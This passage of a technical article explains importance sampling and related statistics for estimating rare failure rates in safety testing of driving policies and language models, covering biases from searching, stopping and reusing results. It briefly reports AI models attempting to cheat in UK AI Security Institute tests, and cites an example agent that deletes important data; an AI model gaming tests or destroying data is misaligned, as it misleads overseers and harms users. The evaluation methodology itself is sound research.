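where Y is a failure drawn from the failure-conditional distribution. The quantity w/(np) is the amount that one failure adds to the estimate, as a fraction of p. So a failure picked at random from ordinary use must almost never be able to change the estimate noticeably by itself.

In the lopsided campaign, a rain failure adds 0.7% of p to the estimate and a glare failure adds 667%. Since one ordinary failure in three happens in glare, 1,000 tests are far too few, and the number has to be many times 6,667. For random testing, every weight is 1 and the condition becomes np → ∞, so the expected number of failures has to grow without limit. Beh and colleagues show that the expected number of failures also has to grow without limit under any other proposal, but that this is not always sufficient. The lopsided campaign, for example, has 100 failures, but all of them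 happened in rain.

### When random testing may converge faster

An estimator that needs fewer tests to be consistent doesn't necessarily converge faster later. Beh and colleagues study a normally distributed quantity that exceeds a high threshold, as with the gusts. The normal distribution closest to the failure-conditional one has the same mean and variance. When it is used as the proposal, its D approaches about 0.42 as the threshold rises, so the estimator is consistent as long as the number of tests tends to infinity, however slowly.

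The weights have very heavy tails. For the threshold of 4, the fitted proposal has mean 4.23 and variance 0.047, so very strong gusts are much rarer under it than among real failures, and the variance of the weighted score is infinite. Beh and colleagues conjecture from this kind of calculation that random testing may converge faster once there are enough tests for both methods to work.

For the gusts, random testing would eventually overtake the fitted proposal, but on a rough measure only after more than a trillion tests. One in 1,000 draws from the fitted proposal exceeds 4.89, and one in a million exceeds 5.25. Gusts above these levels make up 1.6% and 0.24% of the failure probability. A thousandfold increase in tests thus reduces the share of the failure probability that is typically missed about sevenfold, while it would reduce the error of random testing 32-fold. For the lopsided driver,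 random testing is better even at practical sample sizes.

Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) report this instability in *Beyond exponential tilting*, based on experiments with a randomly disturbed two-dimensional system. Their version of the cross-entropy method appeared precise in most runs, but in a few the estimated relative error was much larger. They trace this to the same mismatch in the tails. D stays finite while the variance is infinite, so a proposal that minimises D may still occasionally produce an enormous weight. Keeping the proposal's spread at the nominal value, as in the earlier gust example, avoids the problem.

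### Why the results look precise

About 90% of lopsided campaigns contain no glare test. Their results have the same distribution as those of a policy that never fails in glare, for which 0.0010 would be the right answer. No calculation on those results, including the observed variance, can therefore distinguish the two policies.

Testers often also report the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted results that would give the same precision. It equals the squared sum of the scores divided by the sum of their squares. Li and colleagues note that it can be calculated directly from the observed relative variation, so it adds no separate evidence. For 100 rain failures with equal weights it is 100, which suggests a 10% error. Some testers calculate it from the weights of all the tests, including safe ones. A campaign of 1,000 tests, all in rain, then has an effective sample size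 of 1,000, the highest possible.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the observed variance is not a valid test of convergence in general. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the observed variance has very probably fallen below it, no matter how badly the proposal fits the target. Their bound on that sample size has 304 digits for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem is a proof of principle. They also give a practical example: they simulate 100 tosses of a fair coin and reweight the results to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Over a million repetitions, the estimated standard deviation stays fairly small, so the estimate wrongly appears to have converged.

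Their alternative is to divide the largest weight in a campaign by the sum of all the weights, and to average this ratio over many simulated campaigns. They suggest 0.01 as a possible limit. A lopsided campaign without glare has a ratio of 0.001, well under this limit. But one glare test carries about as much weight as all the rain tests together, so the campaigns that include one raise the average to about 0.05.

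This check needs only the weights, so the tester can draw millions of scenarios without running the policy on any of them. But it can detect a heavily weighted scenario only if the sample includes it. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample with N equally likely test scenarios, one of which accounts for just over half of the target distribution. If N is a million and the tester draws 1,000 scenarios, the sample almost certainly misses that one. All the weights are then equal and the check passes, even though the estimate leaves out just over half of the target distribution.

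When the tester has a list of scenario classes, counting the tests in each is more informative. An untested class can add at most its own nominal probability to p, even if the policy always fails there. For the driver, untested glare could add up to 0.001. The reported range for p should therefore be 0.0010 to 0.0020, widened somewhat to allow for noise in the rain results. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, this bound is useful only if the combined probability of the untested classes is about that small.

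### Keeping a share of other tests

The standard remedy is a defensive mixture, which draws a share ε of the tests from the nominal distribution. This keeps every weight at or below 1/ε, so the estimate needs at most about 1/ε times as many tests as random testing. The mixture limits the worst case, but it helps little with the lopsided driver, because glare is rare in the nominal distribution too.

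| Proposal | Tests in glare | Chance of no glare failure in 1,000 tests | Tests for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 0.01% | 95% | 223,000 |
| Lopsided, with 10% nominal draws | 0.019% | 91% | 117,000 |
| Lopsided, with 10% spread evenly over the three kinds of weather | 3.3% | 1 in 20 million | 1,040 |
| Lopsided, with 50% of the tests in glare | 50% | Practically zero | 830 |
| Random testing | 0.1% | 61% | 66,600 |

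The nominal draws halve the number of tests needed, but random testing still needs fewer. Spreading the same 10% of draws evenly works far better, although an unexpected failure in normal driving would then have a weight of 30, compared with 10 under the nominal mixture. A tester who isn't sure that normal driving is safe could use some draws of each kind.

Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann (2026), in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, study how large the defensive share should be when the tester learns the proposal from data. The tester builds the proposal from a pilot sample of size N, for example by placing a small bump of probability around each pilot result, and then draws n weighted samples from it. Without a defensive share, their error bound has one term that shrinks like 1/√n and another that depends only on how well the pilot sample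 captured the target. They also prove that no uniform 1/√n guarantee is possible for such proposals, because for every n they can construct a target for which the average error stays above a fixed constant.

With a defensive share δ, the bound on the variance becomes

(1/n) × [V + A·e/δ + B·δ/(1 − δ)]

where V is the variance under the target distribution itself, e measures the error in the learned proposal, and A and B depend on the problem. The bound is finite only if the defensive distribution has heavy enough tails. A small δ gives little protection against errors in the proposal, while a large one wastes tests. If e shrinks like N^(−η), the best δ shrinks like N^(−η/2). With η = 0.4, for example, a pilot sample 100 times as large allows a share 2.5 times smaller.

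Aeckerle-Willems and colleagues write mainly about sampling from a known target, but their results extend to pilot samples aimed at the best proposal for estimating p. The results don't give the tester a number to use, because A, B and e are usually unknown. The error e is also an average over possible pilot samples, and the tester can't tell from a pilot sample alone that it has missed glare. The tester should therefore reduce the share slowly, and only as the evidence for the proposal grows.

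### A separate component for each failure mode

Once the tester knows that glare is dangerous, the best remedy is to give glare its own part of the proposal, as in the fourth row of the table. The same approach works for the landing policy that fails at gusts of 4 or more from either side. An equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred on 4.23 and −4.23, needs about 450 tests for a 10% error, the same number as when the policy fails on one side only.

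Each weight must use the scenario's probability under the whole mixture. Suppose half the tests come from the lopsided proposal and half from a component that tests only glare. If the lopsided half produces a glare failure, dividing by the probability under that half alone gives a weight of 10, and the old problem returns. Dividing by the probability under the mixture, which is about 0.5, gives a weight of 0.002.

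*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) uses this kind of weighting in a method that adapts several proposals at once. The method assigns each promising scenario to the proposal most likely to have produced it, then uses cross-entropy to refit each proposal to its assigned scenarios.

Helal and Elvira tested the method on a problem with three separate failure regions and a failure probability of 0.00348. With 400 draws per round, the relative error was 21% when the draws were split evenly between two proposals and 9% when they were split evenly among four. An older method had errors of 77% and 72% in the same two settings, so using more proposals isn't enough if they all drift to the same place. Helal and Elvira also report that the competing methods gave biased estimates, and that the bias grew when they used fewer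 samples.

The number of modes is known in such a benchmark but not for a new policy. Extra components help avoid missing a mode only if one of them starts close enough to find it. Searches with different starting points and different scores for near misses can find candidate modes, even if they don't estimate p.

### Predicting when a missing mode will matter

Choi and Glynn propose a measure that shows how accuracy improves with the number of tests when a proposal favours one failure mode. They consider failures whose probability shrinks exponentially as a problem grows in size k, while the number of tests grows like e^(rk). If the relative error then behaves like e^(−δk), δ is the *logarithmic relative accuracy*. Every kind of failure puts a limit on δ:

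extra rarity compared with the most likely failure + ½ × (r − the rate needed to draw it)

The second term counts as zero when r is too small to produce that kind of failure. The smallest of these sums gives δ.

In one example, a random walk fails if its average ends above an upper limit or, less likely, below a lower one, and the proposal distribution shifts tests towards the more likely failure. Accuracy improves with more tests at first, then stops improving because the less likely failure, still unexplored, has become the main source of error. It improves again only when the tests start to reach that failure. Random testing reaches it earlier and is eventually more accurate.

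The lopsided driver follows the same pattern. A typical campaign's estimate is off by about a third from a few hundred tests up to roughly 20,000, when the first glare failure is expected. Random testing has a relative error of 82% after 1,000 tests and reaches a third after about 6,000. The lopsided proposal is therefore better for a tester who can run only 1,000 tests and wants the order of magnitude, but it is unsuitable for 10% accuracy. Choi and Glynn similarly argue that the better estimator depends on the budget and the accuracy required, so comparing variances is not enough to choose one.

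They also show that at this exponential scale a mixture is as accurate as its best component. This result ignores constant factors, which can matter in practice. If half the draws are nominal, those draws almost never fail, and the weights of failures from the other half roughly double. The measure's main limitation is that calculating it requires knowing which kinds of failure exist and how likely they are. It is useful for comparing proposals for a system that someone can model, but it can't be used to detect an unknown mode from a test log.

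### Random tests alongside the adaptive ones

Uesato and colleagues suggested running random tests in parallel as a safeguard, but comparing the two totals takes many tests. The tester needs about 29,000 random runs for an 80% chance of detecting that the true value is 0.0015 rather than 0.0010, using a one-sided test at the usual 5% significance level. That is nearly half the number needed to estimate p itself with a 10% error.

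Looking at where the random failures occur is much more efficient. A random run fails in glare with probability 0.0005, so the first such failure takes about 2,000 runs on average and appears within 6,000 with 95% probability. That failure shows that the proposal does not adequately cover a mode. The tester can then add a glare component to the proposal and run new weighted tests.

A failure mode with a probability of 10⁻⁹ is unlikely to show up in a parallel random test, or among the scenarios that the proposal draws from the nominal distribution. If even that risk is unacceptable, the tester has to rely on searches and on knowledge of how the system works.

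### When the nominal distribution is wrong

Full coverage doesn't help if the tester has the wrong idea of ordinary use. If the assumed nominal probabilities are P̂(x) and the true ones are P(x), the weighted estimate converges to Σ P̂(x)f(x), which differs from p by

Σ [P̂(x) − P(x)] f(x)

This formula doesn't include the proposal, so changing the proposal cannot reduce the error. Random tests in a simulator have the same error because they draw from the same assumed distribution. The nominal share of a defensive mixture also draws from that distribution.

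Adaptive testing concentrates on rare conditions, whose frequencies are the hardest to know. Suppose the tester estimates how often rain and glare occur from a record of 10,000 ordinary drives, which contains about 100 drives in rain and 10 in glare. Even if the tester knew every f(x) exactly, the estimate of p would have a relative error of about 12%. With a record of only 1,000 drives, there is a 37% chance that glare never appears. A tester who took that record literally would give glare a nominal probability of zero. Every glare failure in the tests would then have zero weight in the estimate, even though half of all glare tests end in failure.

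Wrong assumptions about how often conditions occur together can cause larger errors. Suppose heavy rain and a blocked lane each occur on 1% of drives, and the policy fails only when they occur together. A tester who treats them as independent will estimate that they coincide on 0.01% of drives. But if flooding blocks lanes so often that half of the drives in heavy rain meet a blocked lane, the true figure is 0.5%, and the estimate is 50 times too low. The model's separate frequencies for heavy rain and blocked lanes would still match the records.

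Better data on ordinary use can correct these errors, often without new tests. If the tester has kept the failure rate for each class, they can replace the old nominal probabilities in Σ P(x)f(x) with the new ones. If glare turns out to be twice as common as assumed, p rises from 0.0015 to 0.0020. The tester can also report a range. If the true frequencies of rain and glare may be anywhere from half to twice the assumed values, p lies between 0.00075 and 0.0030.

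This works only if each class's failure rate still applies. If the rain in the tests was drizzle but the new city gets downpours, the 10% failure rate may no longer hold, and the tester has to divide rain into finer classes and test them again.

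## Bias from searching, stopping and reusing results

Even with correct weights and the right nominal distribution, a tester can bias a safety estimate by using the results to choose which scenario to report, when to stop, how to weight the rounds or where to retest a repaired policy. This is easy to do in adaptive testing, because the tester looks at the results after every round. Using the results to change the proposal does not bias the estimate.

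### Why changing the proposal is safe

Let Z_k be the weighted score of test k, which is the importance weight if the policy fails and 0 if it doesn't. The tester may use all earlier results to choose the proposal Q_k. Once those results are in, Q_k is fixed, so the average of Z_k given everything that came before is

Σ Q_k(x) × [P(x)/Q_k(x)] × f(x) = p

Each difference Z_k − p therefore averages zero, whatever happened earlier. A running sum of such terms is a *martingale*, a model of a player's winnings in a fair game. If the number of tests is fixed in advance, the final sum averages zero, so the plain average of the scores is an unbiased estimate of p.

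Owen and Zhou (2019), in *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling*, point out that the results are also uncorrelated, although later tests depend on earlier ones. If j comes before k, (Z_j − p)(Z_k − p) averages zero because Z_k − p averages zero whatever the value of Z_j. The variance of the overall average is therefore the same as if the tests were independent.

### Active testing

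The argument has to change slightly when the tester draws from a fixed pool without repeats. Suppose a model has answered N questions, but an expert can grade only M of the answers. Each draw removes a question from the pool, so later draws can no longer reach it, and ordinary importance weights give a biased result. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights that remove this bias. The m-th graded answer gets the weight

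v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1]

where q_m is the probability with which the tester drew it from the remaining pool. If all draws are uniform, every weight is 1. If the tester grades the whole pool, every weight is again 1, because the plain average is then exact. With 1,000 questions and 100 grades, a first draw made at five times the uniform probability has weight 0.28, and one made at a fifth of the uniform probability has weight 4.6. A question with no chance of selection still drops out of the estimate.

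Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, use these weights to evaluate image classifiers. They draw images in proportion to the loss that a second model predicts, and give every image a minimum probability so that the weights stay bounded. They needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection on two simpler datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Without the weights, the estimates clearly overstated the error. When they instead used one classifier's own uncertainty to guide the draws, the estimate was worse than under random selection, probably because the classifier was confident about some of its mistakes.

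A shortcut is to use the second model to predict the loss on the whole pool and report the average prediction. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) notes that this can work well with very few labels but loses the guarantee, because any error in the predictions directly affects the estimate.

### Reporting the worst scenario found

Suppose a tester runs 50 tests on each of 100 scenario types and reports the type with the most failures. If every type has a true failure rate of 10%, the reported type typically has 11 failures out of 50, or 22%. An ordinary exact 95% confidence interval for 11 failures runs from about 12% to 36%. In 92% of such searches, the interval for the reported type excludes the true rate of 10%.

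Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives three definitions of its size. One compares the highest estimate with the highest true value, and another compares it with the true value of the selected option. A developer who wants to know how dangerous the selected scenario is needs the comparison with the selected option.

Fifty new tests of the selected type would give 10% on average, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The tester can also keep the old data and widen the interval to allow for 100 comparisons, most simply with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error by 100. The lower limit for the worst type then falls to about 6%, so the interval no longer excludes the true rate.

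The same problem affects language-model benchmarks when developers try many prompts and report the best score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called SIREN. Given a final shortlist of prompts, SIREN splits a separate set of questions in half. It uses one half to set a weight for each prompt and the other to measure the weighted average score, then averages the results over ten such splits. Its confidence intervals account for noise in both the scores and the weights, and are valid for large sets of questions if the weights change smoothly with the scores.

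The team tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven models, four search budgets and two ways of searching for prompts. The table shows how far each reported score was from a reference value, in percentage points. "Held-out" means the program picked the best prompt on one part of the questions and scored it on another, with the results averaged over many splits.

| Questions and search method | Best prompt, same questions | Best prompt, held-out questions | SIREN |
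|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

Most of the gap between the first column and SIREN comes from how the reference value is defined, not from the winner's curse. The reference value is the score of SIREN's own weighted mixture of prompts, and the weights are nearly equal. For example, a prompt that scores 40% gets a weight of 52.5%, and one that scores 30% gets 47.5%. The mixture is therefore worse than the best prompt even on new questions. The difference between the first two columns better measures the bias from reusing questions, and it is only 0.7 to 0.9 points. That can still matter when two systems are close. For mathematics with random search, the reused score was right about whether tuning had helped in 21 of 44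 comparisons, and SIREN's was right in 42, though "right" here again refers to SIREN's mixture.

### Selection-aware stress testing

A team often makes two such choices in a row, first picking the best version of an agent on a benchmark, then searching the same results for kinds of task where that version loses its advantage. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses both choices with one procedure. The versions it compares are *workflows*, different ways of having the same language model plan, act and check its work.

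A stress test here is a rule that gives some tasks more weight than others. The rule may use only what is known before the agent starts, such as the length of the goal or the tools required. If s(W) is the score that the rule gives task W, the task's weight is s(W) divided by the average score. The quantity of interest is the weighted average difference in success between two workflows. The procedure has five steps:

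1. Split the tasks into a discovery set and a confirmation set, keeping all runs of one task together, and list every claim to be tested.
2. On the discovery set, choose the best workflow and the rule that most weakens its advantage. Reject rules that rest on too few tasks or move too far from the original mix.
3. Repeat the search on resampled discovery tasks to see whether it keeps finding a similar rule.
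4. Freeze the rule and apply it to the confirmation set.
5. Calculate confidence bounds that hold for all the listed claims at once.

The procedure can confirm a claim or fail to confirm it. It can also find no permissible rule, find too few relevant tasks in the confirmation set, or abstain because the rule is unstable.

The guarantee follows from the split because the rule depends only on the discovery results, not on the confirmation tasks. Xu and colleagues prove that the joint bounds have the stated coverage as the number of confirmation tasks grows, even for a claim that the team picks after seeing all the bounds. The proof assumes that the confirmation tasks are independent draws from one distribution and that the task weights are bounded. It does not cover the stratified split that the team used in its experiments with agents.

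In simulations with at least 1,000 tasks, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 94.75% to 95.30% of the time. In a direct comparison at 1,000 tasks, coverage was 93.6% with separate discovery and confirmation sets and 91.6% when both steps used the same data. The drop in coverage was small, perhaps because the search had only 19 candidate rules.

The standard bounds were less reliable with small samples. With 40 confirmation tasks, they covered all the true values in only 90.6% to 93.5% of simulations. A more conservative version, based on the Bonferroni correction and the t distribution, reached 96.4% to 97.6%. However, it detected a ten-point weakness only 3.9% of the time when the effective sample size after weighting was 20 tasks, and 40% of the time when it was 100. In another simulation, with 200 confirmation tasks, the whole procedure found and confirmed a planted weakness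 in 64.6% of trials.

The team then compared three workflows on 80 tasks from τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools while talking to a user. ReAct is a basic loop of reasoning and tool use. Plan + Verifier adds a plan and a model that checks the actions, and Confirmation Gate asks for approval before irreversible actions. Each workflow ran twice on every task with each of two language models, for a total of 480 runs per model.

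With Qwen3-8B, Plan + Verifier beat ReAct by 3.75 points on the 40 discovery tasks, or three more successes in 80 runs. On the 40 confirmation tasks, the difference was zero. In the search for weaknesses, Plan + Verifier was expected to look weak under the rule that departed most from the original mix, but it was 13 points ahead on the confirmation tasks, with a standard error of 14. With Qwen2.5-7B, the procedure selected Confirmation Gate, whose 2.5-point lead on the confirmation tasks was also well within the noise. None of the 20 claims was confirmed, and the rules scored at most 0.37 for stability, below the required 0.60.

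The verifier may still help. The measured difference of zero had a standard error of 7.9 points, so the test could easily have missed a real gain of 3.75 points. At that noise level, a test of this one claim would need about 1,100 confirmation tasks to have an 80% chance of confirming such a gain. Many of the tasks also didn't help compare the workflows, because with Qwen3-8B all three workflows failed in 104 of the 160 combinations of task and random seed.

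The stability check can also prevent the procedure from reporting real effects. In a test with 1,001 law questions, the researchers changed 70% of the correct answers in a group of 40 to wrong ones. The procedure found a drop of 5.5 points under its chosen weights, with an interval from 2.2 to 8.9, but abstained because resampling gave different rules. Such a result gives a safety team reason to investigate further, even if it isn't yet ready to publish.

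### Stopping at a failure

Suppose a tester runs random tests until the first failure, at test N, and reports 1/N. The average report is

p ln(1/p)/(1 − p)

For p = 0.01, the average report is about 0.047, nearly five times the true value. This ratio grows as failures become rarer, reaching about 14 for p = 10⁻⁶.

The error comes from dividing by N, which gives the most weight to the campaigns that happened to end early. Before that division, the martingale still averages zero, because at the first failure the scores add up to 1, the sum of the differences is 1 − pN, and N averages 1/p.

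The remedy is to stop at the r-th failure, with r at least 2, and report (r − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of tests run. *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (2010) gives this as the unbiased estimator with the least variance. *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2010) traces the stopping rule to Haldane in 1945. The rule is useful for rare failures because the estimate's relative precision depends on r and hardly at all on the failure probability p. Nine failures are enough for 95% confidence that the estimate is within a factor of two of the true value, but the tester doesn't know beforehand how many tests that will take.

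Stopping early can also make an estimated failure rate too low. Suppose a tester tries a scenario class ten times, drops it if nothing fails, and otherwise runs 90 more tests. If the class really fails 10% of the time, the tester drops it in 35% of cases and records a rate of zero. The average recorded rate is 6.9%. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that plain averages are biased downwards under a broad range of procedures that collect more data where early results are high. So if earlier failures decided how many tests each class got, a tester who multiplies each class's nominal probability by its observed failure rate and adds up the results will tend to underestimate p. The average of the Z_k does not have this bias.

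### Intervals that allow stopping at any time

A tester may also keep testing until the result is good enough. To show with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below 0.0015, a tester can plan 2,000 tests and allow no failures, about 3,160 and allow one, 4,200 and allow two, or 5,170 and allow three. Each plan is valid if the tester chooses it beforehand. But a tester who starts with the first plan and moves to the next whenever a failure rules out the current one will pass a policy that fails at exactly 0.0015 about 11% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

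Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with, say, 95% probability. The tester can then stop at any moment and for any reason. One way to build it is to imagine betting against each possible value m of the failure probability. The bet starts with one unit of money, and each test multiplies it by

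1 + λ(Z_k − m)

where the tester sets the stake λ before the test, within limits that keep the money from going negative. If m is the true value, the money stays the same on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The confidence sequence contains every m whose bet has not yet reached 20.

To rule out failure probabilities of 0.0015 or more, the tester bets on safe runs. Staking half the permitted maximum multiplies the money by about 1.00075 after a safe run and by 0.5 after a failure. The money reaches 20 after about 3,990 tests if there are no failures, 4,910 if there is one and 5,840 if there are two. Staking the maximum takes 2,000 tests, the same as the fixed plan, but a single failure loses all the money.

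Bets on weighted results must also allow for the largest possible weight, because a heavily weighted failure could still occur. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) divides every score by the maximum weight, calculates the interval, then multiplies the interval by that weight. When an interval uses only the range of the scores, its width grows in proportion to the maximum weight, which can make adaptive sampling slower than random sampling. Betting reduces this widening by adapting to the observed variance.

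Some of the penalty is unavoidable. Suppose the tester of the invented driver draws 10% of scenarios from the nominal distribution and the rest from rain and glare, and doesn't want to assume that normal driving is safe. After n tests with no failure in normal driving, such failures could still contribute as much as about 30/n to p. Bringing this below a tenth of p takes 200,000 tests. Random testing would need about 180,000 for an upper limit that close to the estimate, so concentrating on rain and glare no longer saves any tests. If half the draws are nominal, the number falls to 40,000. A tester who needs an upper limit should therefore take far more nominal draws than one who only needs an estimate.

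Hsu and Shekhar also found that plain random sampling was hard to improve on in their simulations. When some questions had a very small chance of selection, the betting limits became so tight that an adaptive rule did much worse than uniform draws, even when the true probabilities were known. They were measuring average accuracy, where adaptive sampling helps less than it does with rare failures, whose probabilities vary much more between scenarios. Their variance-reducing rule draws each question in proportion to √(p_i(1 − p_i)), where p_i is the chance of a correct answer, and this varies only from 0.3 to 0.5 when p_i is between 0.1 and 0.9.

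### Using the same results twice

Fitting a new proposal to old results is safe as long as those results keep their old weights. Suppose the invented driver's tester runs 100 tests in each kind of weather and sees 10 failures in rain and 50 in glare. The correct weights are 0.03 for rain and 0.003 for glare, so the estimate is 0.45/300 = 0.0015. The tester then refits the proposal to two thirds rain and one third glare. If the tester reweights the same 300 tests as if they had come from the new proposal, the weights become 0.015 and 0.003, and the estimate drops to 0.0010.

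A similar problem arises when several rounds are combined by weighting each one by one over its observed variance, which is meant to give precise rounds more influence. When failures have equal weights and are a small share of the tests, a round's observed variance is roughly proportional to its number of failures, so rounds with few failures get the most influence. For two rounds with 2 and 8 failures, the combined figure is 3.2 instead of 5. With many rounds that average five failures each, it approaches about 3.9, which is 22% too low. A round with no failures has an observed variance of zero and would get infinite weight.

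Missed failure modes make this worse. The earlier lopsided campaign usually misses glare. When it is combined in this way with 1,000 tests under the two-thirds split, it gets 61% of the weight, but based on its true variance, it should get 0.3%.

Owen and Zhou recommend fixing the weights beforehand and making the weight of round k proportional to √k. With ten rounds, the first gets 4% of the weight and the last 14%. The estimate stays unbiased because the weights don't depend on the results. If the variance of round k falls like k^(−y), for any y between 0 and 1, the combined variance is at most 9/8 of what the best weights would give.

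That bound assumes steady, moderate improvement. In the gust example, the variance falls about 7,000-fold between the first round and the final proposal. Weighting four equal rounds by √k would give about 190 times the variance of the last round alone. A tester who expects such rapid progress should decide in advance to leave the early rounds out of the estimate.

### Repairing a policy and retesting it

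Developers naturally retest a repaired policy on the scenarios it failed, but the result can look good even if the repair did nothing. The earlier log for the invented driver contained 60 failures in rain and 150 in glare. If the tester reruns each of these scenarios once in the same weather with the unchanged policy, the policy will fail about 6 of the 60 and 75 of the 150. The other 129 failures, or 61%, will appear to have been fixed. The tester should run each scenario many times before and after the repair.

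A real repair can also be too narrow, so *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) requires a good repair to fix unobserved failures of the same type as well. In an example from software, *Bounded Exhaustive Search of Alloy Specification Repairs* (2021) reports that a tool called ARepair changed 1,751 of 2,209 faulty specifications so that they passed automatically generated tests, but only 197 of the repairs were correct.

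Better tests reduce the problem. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own reusable instructions and code. The researchers' program runs a fixed set of tests before accepting a change, and allows up to three repairs after a failure. The researchers then ran hidden tests on the accepted versions.

| Repairs before acceptance | Tests used for repair: passed | Hidden tests: passed | Share of cases |
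|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4% | 91.0% | 75.3% |
| 1 | 95.6% | 89.7% | 16.4% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 87.9% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 85.4% | 2.2% |

The gap is 5.4 points without any repair, because the program accepts only changes that do well on the visible tests. It grows to 7.4 points in the last row, but that row represents only about seven of the 300 cases. Using tests that demanded an exact match with old outputs gave much worse results, with 71.0% of hidden tests passed.

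Importance weights can't remove the bias that comes from retesting a model on the failures used to repair it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish this kind of bias, where the test examples also shaped the model, from the bias of choosing which examples to test, which weights can remove. Developers can set aside some of the failures in each mode before the repair begins and use them only for the retest, which shows whether the repair carries over to similar scenarios.

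### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Cost in the examples | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh confirmation sample | 50 more tests after a search of 5,000 | Any reuse of the confirmation sample |
| Selection-aware interval | No new tests, but about three times as many for the same precision with 100 types | Choices outside the planned list |
| Interval valid at any stopping time | About 3,990 tests without a failure instead of 2,000 | Choosing the worst scenario, and retesting on failures used for repair |

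A fresh sample usually takes the fewest resources when the search has narrowed the question to one scenario or one policy. Selection-aware intervals make more sense when each new test takes a lot of resources or the tester wants to make claims about many scenarios at once. Intervals that are valid at any time suit a tester who can't predict how many tests will be enough, and they can also be used with a fresh sample.

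If a policy fails its confirmation sample and the developers use the failures to repair it, the next version needs a new sample. Repeating this until a version passes reintroduces the stopping problem. With five attempts at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one policy passes is 23% even if all five have a failure rate exactly at the permitted limit. To keep the total at 5%, the team can allow a 1% chance of passing at that limit on each attempt, which raises the number of failure-free tests needed per attempt from 2,000 to about 3,070.

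## Estimating rare failures of language models

Importance weighting can also be used to estimate how often a language model fails, but this is usually harder than in a driving simulator. A simulator represents each scenario as numbers, includes a model of ordinary traffic, and detects collisions automatically. For a language model, the scenarios are texts, and nobody has a reliable model of which prompts people will write. A second model, the *judge*, often has to identify which outputs count as failures.

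One prompt can also lead to many different outputs. Let P(x) be the nominal probability of prompt x, and M(y|x) the probability that the model responds to it with output y. Then

p = Σ P(x) Σ M(y|x) c(x, y)

where c(x, y) is 1 if the output is a failure and 0 otherwise. The inner sum is f(x), the chance of failure on that prompt. A model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. A tester with access to these probabilities can multiply them to get M(y|x) exactly. No such calculation exists for P(x).

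### Prompts of unknown frequency

Developers can learn about P(x) from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers monitoring of internal deployment and "deployment simulation" as well as fixed test sets. But a new product has no usage records, and a rare prompt can quickly become common if someone posts it online as a trick that works.

As with the frequencies of rain and glare, a tester who doesn't know P(x) can still report a range. Suppose a model fails on one in 10,000 medical questions and one in a million other prompts. If medical questions make up between 1% and 5% of use, p is between about 2 and 6 in a million.

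Testers also have fewer near misses to learn from when working with text. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses the example of an agent that deletes important data. Testers can tell afterwards whether this happened, but they have no obvious way to score how close a safe run came to it.

### Failures that the judge gets wrong

When failures are rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber them even if its error rate is small. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 outputs, and the judge detects 90% of the failures but wrongly flags one safe output in 1,000. The judge then flags about 0.109% of all outputs, which is 11 times the true failure rate, and 92% of the flags are false alarms.

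Importance weights don't correct the judge's errors, because the estimate converges to the rate of flagged outputs whichever proposal distribution is used. Adaptation can also make the search less useful, because a cross-entropy update fitted to the flagged outputs would move the tests mainly towards prompts whose outputs the judge wrongly flags.

People can check the flagged outputs. In a million random tests, they would read about 1,090 outputs and find 90 real failures. The other ten failures would be among the nearly 999,000 outputs that the judge passed, so the estimate would still be 10% too low. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had this problem when it counted models' attempts to cheat in its tests. It revised its automated monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had identified. It still treats the counts as lower bounds because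 the monitor may miss some attempts.

### Searching the versions of a question

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* needs no judge because it uses school mathematics questions with known answers. It turns nine questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions. One template is about finding the total length of the remoras attached to a fish as a percentage of the fish's length. The nominal distribution gives every version the same probability, so p describes this set of questions and not what users ask.

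The model answers each version K times and fails if its most common answer is wrong or there is a tie. The cross-entropy method keeps a separate list of probabilities for each blank and refits it to the weighted failures. It runs for ten rounds of 500 to 100,000 questions each, with a step size of 0.1. A value that never appears in a failure therefore keeps at least 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its starting probability. The final proposal also includes 10%, 30% or 50% nominal draws, which caps the weights at 10, 3.3 or 2 respectively.

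The method works when a few values cause most of the failures. In a question about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's failures occurred when the ratio included exactly one cup of water, which the model wrongly converted into teaspoons. In a question about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

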